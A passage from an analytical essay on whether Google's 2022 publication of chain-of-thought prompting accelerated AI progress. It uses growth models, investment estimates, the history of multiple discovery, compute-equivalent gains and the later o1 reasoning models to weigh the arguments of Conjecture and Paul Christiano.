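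Shah also made a more general point. If capability C grows at a steady exponential rate, then dC/dt = kC, where k is a constant, and C(t) = C₀eᵏᵗ. A discovery that immediately multiplies capability by J changes this to

J · C₀eᵏᵗ = C₀eᵏ⁽ᵗ ⁺ ˢ⁾, where s = (ln J)/k.

The new curve is the old one shifted earlier by the same amount of time, s, at every point. If capability doubles every year, a discovery worth three months of progress multiplies capability by about 1.19.

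| Milestone, compared with today's capability | Arrival without the discovery | Arrival with it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 years | 1 year 9 months |
| 16 times | 4 years | 3 years 9 months |
| 1,024 times | 10 years | 9 years 9 months |

Conjecture was right that the lead in capability grows, from 0.19 times today's level at the start to 194 times today's level after ten years. But the horizontal gap between the curves, which is the one that matters for how much time is left, stays at three months.

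Conjecture's side replied with an example about money that contains the same confusion. If a discovery brings in an extra $2 billion of investment now and this grows by 20% a year, it becomes $12.4 billion after ten years. If the discovery had come a year later, the investment would be $10.3 billion at that date and would reach $12.4 billion one year after that, so the delay would still be one year.

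Shah's calculation assumes a discovery that nobody else would have made. Others would have found chain-of-thought prompting, so publishing it early had an even smaller effect than Shah calculated. Under steady exponential growth, capability a year from now is the same whether a discovery doubles it today or at the end of the year. If a second group would have found the technique a year later, publishing it early did not change when milestones beyond that year arrive.

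### If progress feeds on itself

One commenter accepted Shah's point about exponentials but suggested that compounding might matter in a hyperbolic model, where the growth rate rises as AI improves. This could happen if AI helps with AI research.

A simple version is dC/dt = aC². Let today's capability be 1 and let a be 0.1 per year. Growth then speeds up until capability, in this model, becomes infinite after ten years. A technique that doubles capability today cuts the remaining time to five years. If a second group had instead found it a year later, the doubling would have cut the remaining nine years to four and a half. Capability would then have become infinite 5.5 years from today, so the earlier discovery gains six months.

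The table shows how much earlier distant milestones arrive when one group finds a technique that doubles capability.

| Growth | Nobody else would have found it | Another group would have found it a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every year | 1 year | No change |
| Hyperbolic, ten years from the runaway point | 5 years | 6 months |

If a technique multiplies capability by J and would otherwise have come d years later, the hyperbolic model gives a gain of d(1 − 1/J) years, which is always less than d. The same limit holds for any model in which progress depends only on what people have achieved so far. When people find the technique d years later, they already have everything they would have had at the earlier date, plus d years of other progress. Feedback can preserve part of a head start that would otherwise disappear, but it can't lengthen it.

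That limit doesn't hold if a publication permanently changes the field's direction. Conjecture's side argued something like this about GPT-2 and GPT-3. It thought these models had committed the field to large general-purpose language models when other designs, such as many small networks working on parts of a problem, had been possible. The case is weaker for Google's 2022 paper, because there is little sign that the laboratories were about to choose anything other than reasoning in text.

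Christiano believed that slower progress later would partly offset any acceleration in 2023. He thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced in 2023 would bring the decisive systems forward by only half a year, because building chips, training researchers and raising money all take time. He also thought a year close to the arrival of dangerous AI might be worth twice as much for safety as a year in 2023, since researchers would have more realistic systems to study. On those numbers, the world would lose a year in 2023 and regain half a year later that counts double, leaving no net loss for safety. He still judged faster progress in 2023 to be probably harmful on balance, but he considered ignorance of chain of thought an especially poor way to delay it, because someone could correct that ignorance quickly at any time.

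A researcher from AI Impacts, a group that studies technological change, had some evidence against the idea that progress slows after a large advance. In preliminary data on AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. If so, a field that jumps ahead stays ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The researcher warned that the dataset was small and the statistics were not rigorous, so the evidence is little more than a reason to doubt Christiano's half-year figure.

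### The investment argument

Both sides agreed that a technique could speed up AI by attracting money, but they disagreed about how much. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which Christiano posted in January 2023, participants gave some numerical estimates of this effect for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT.

A critic estimated that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment, an increase of 2% to 5% on a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano guessed that such an increase would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities, by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Never releasing ChatGPT might have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

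By Shah's formula, if investment grows by 20% a year, a lasting increase of 2% to 5% brings every later level of investment forward by about six to fourteen weeks. Christiano's figure for AGI is lower because money is only one input, and he mentioned diminishing returns and the need for skilled people. The critic thought this figure was still too low, because the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending and might count for three to five times as much. The critic also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made a large difference by starting a race.

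Nobody has measured how much of ChatGPT's appeal came from writing out steps. If it was a tenth, Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks would fall to about one to three days.

In these sums, a demonstration adds a fixed amount of money, but it might instead change how fast investment grows. If a striking product raises that growth from 20% to 40% a year, releasing it a year earlier brings every later level of investment forward by about five and a half months. If nothing else would ever have set off the boom, the gap between investment with and without the product keeps widening, and Conjecture's graph becomes roughly correct.

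ChatGPT looks more like this second kind of event. Within five months of its release, Google had merged its two main AI laboratories, and companies that had neglected large language models began to spend heavily on them. Christiano's estimate of a few weeks was therefore probably too low for ChatGPT. Google's chain-of-thought paper prompted no comparable reaction in the ten months before ChatGPT came out. o1 reportedly led a competitor to change its whole research agenda, even though OpenAI had published the results but not the method. The investment argument applies more to showing the public what AI can do than to publishing how it works.

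### Multiple discovery

Christiano's claim that people would have tried the technique anyway belongs to an old debate about invention. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention becomes likely once a culture has the necessary knowledge and tools, so no particular inventor is essential.

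Robert Merton took this further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), which drew on 264 multiple discoveries he had studied with Elinor Barber. Merton proposed that multiple discovery is the normal case, and that many discoveries with only one known discoverer would have been made by others too if publication had not stopped them. A scientist who reads that a rival has solved a problem usually stops working on it and leaves no record of having been close. Similarly, after chain-of-thought prompting was published in January 2022, nobody had a reason to publish it as their own discovery, so the number of groups that would have done so is unknown.

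In the eighteen months after the first AI Dungeon posts, Latitude, EleutherAI, Reynolds and McDonell, Parascandolo and Google's scratchpad team all used or proposed written steps. That is about one group every three or four months. The rate of independent discovery would be lower if some of them got the idea from others, but the idea plainly did not depend on one person. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author on the *AI 2027* scenario, included chain-of-thought reasoning in a forecast of how AI would develop.

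A discovery that many people make may still take a long time to have any effect. By Merton's count, at least ten years separated the discoveries in about a third of the 264 cases. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until several researchers reached similar results in 1900. The simultaneous rediscovery suggests that genetics was bound to come by then, but it still came 34 years after Mendel published.

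Conjecture made a related point by comparing research to markets, which are efficient only when well-informed people compete in them. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the frontier of machine learning and commercial pressure was low, so an idea that looked obvious might go unused. Fifteen months passed before anyone ran an inexpensive test of Reynolds and McDonell's prompt, which supports this.

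The rate of one discovery every few months therefore applies only to finding the trick. Of those groups, only Google's published a broad comparison in ordinary English across many kinds of problem, and one case is little basis for estimating how long the next such comparison would have taken. Better models would probably have shortened the wait, since they made the effect easier to notice.

Christiano made a similar prediction about his own technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that if people had not adopted it, the likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well, not that nobody had tried it. His claim is stronger than the one about chain of thought because it implies that the result would have arrived even without the method.

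Conjecture also objected to such reasoning because, if every safety researcher decides that their own contribution to AI progress makes no difference, the contributions add up. Christiano answered with an estimate. He assumed that safety researchers make up 1% to 10% of AI researchers, that they advance capabilities a tenth as much as people who work on capabilities directly, and that a month of faster AI does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. Multiplying these gives harm worth 1% to 10% of the value of the safety work.

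The second assumption matters most, and Christiano said that many people in the field would put it at 100% or even 1,000%. At 100%, the estimated harm rises to between 0.1 and 1 times the benefit, and at 1,000% it rises to between 1 and 10 times. The estimate is relevant to projects such as MIRI's Visible Thoughts, but it has little bearing on Google's prompting papers, whose purpose was to make models more capable.

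### How much computing power the technique was worth

Even if publication brought chain-of-thought prompting forward by only a few months, those months would matter more if the technique greatly improved models' capabilities. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring a technique's benefit by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing power a developer would have to use in training to get the same improvement without it. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

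Google's own results allow a rough comparison between chain-of-thought prompting and additional training compute. On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 29.9% with chains of thought, while the 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 17.9% without them. The larger model took almost nine times as much compute to train, because it had almost nine times as many parameters and Google trained both on about the same amount of text. On this test, the technique therefore raised scores more than an almost ninefold increase in training compute did. It helped far less on everyday-knowledge questions, adding under two points to the largest model's score.

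If a laboratory quadruples its training compute every year, a ninefold increase takes about nineteen months. Google would have had to wait roughly that long to get the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting on word problems from larger models alone. This does not measure how much publication sped up the field, because a competitor without the paper would have lacked the benefit only until it found the technique for itself.

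The gain from reasoning models is harder to express this way, because no ordinary model of any size was comparable on hard maths. The smallest model that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions was less than a hundredth of the size of GPT-3, yet it beat GPT-4o at competition maths, though not at science. That suggests a very large gain in maths, but the small model had learned from a much larger one.

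The measure also includes only the compute used in training. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens for each answer, so part of its advantage comes from using more compute each time it runs.

### What o1 settled

In February 2023, Christiano asked what large gain came from training models on chains of thought. OpenAI's o1 showed such a gain nineteen months later, solving eight times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o. Conjecture had been right that such training could make models much more capable, and had seen this when the public examples were still modest.

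But o1 doesn't show that publication was responsible. Conjecture had described laboratories fine-tuning on a published trick, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning and, by its researchers' accounts, was already working towards this in 2021, before Google's paper. This is consistent with Christiano's claim about ease of discovery, and even strengthens it for OpenAI, the laboratory that mattered most.

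His claim that laboratories adopted the idea quickly has held up less well, since even Noam Brown of OpenAI thinks reasoning models could have come earlier. The laboratories were slow to develop an idea they already had, as Conjecture's argument about inefficient markets would predict. By then the training method, the base models and the decision to invest were holding them back, so learning of the prompting trick a few months sooner would have helped them little.

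Jason Wei, the lead author of Google's 2022 paper, has since described the change in similar terms in a blog post, *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*. He writes that imitation is necessary at first, but that a learner who wants to "beat the teacher" has to learn from its own attempts. He also writes that tasks with easily checked answers have become more important since reinforcement learning "finally works in a general sense". Wei was not writing about the effects of publication, but on his account, copying worked examples, which is all a model had to do with the 2022 prompts, is only the start of training.
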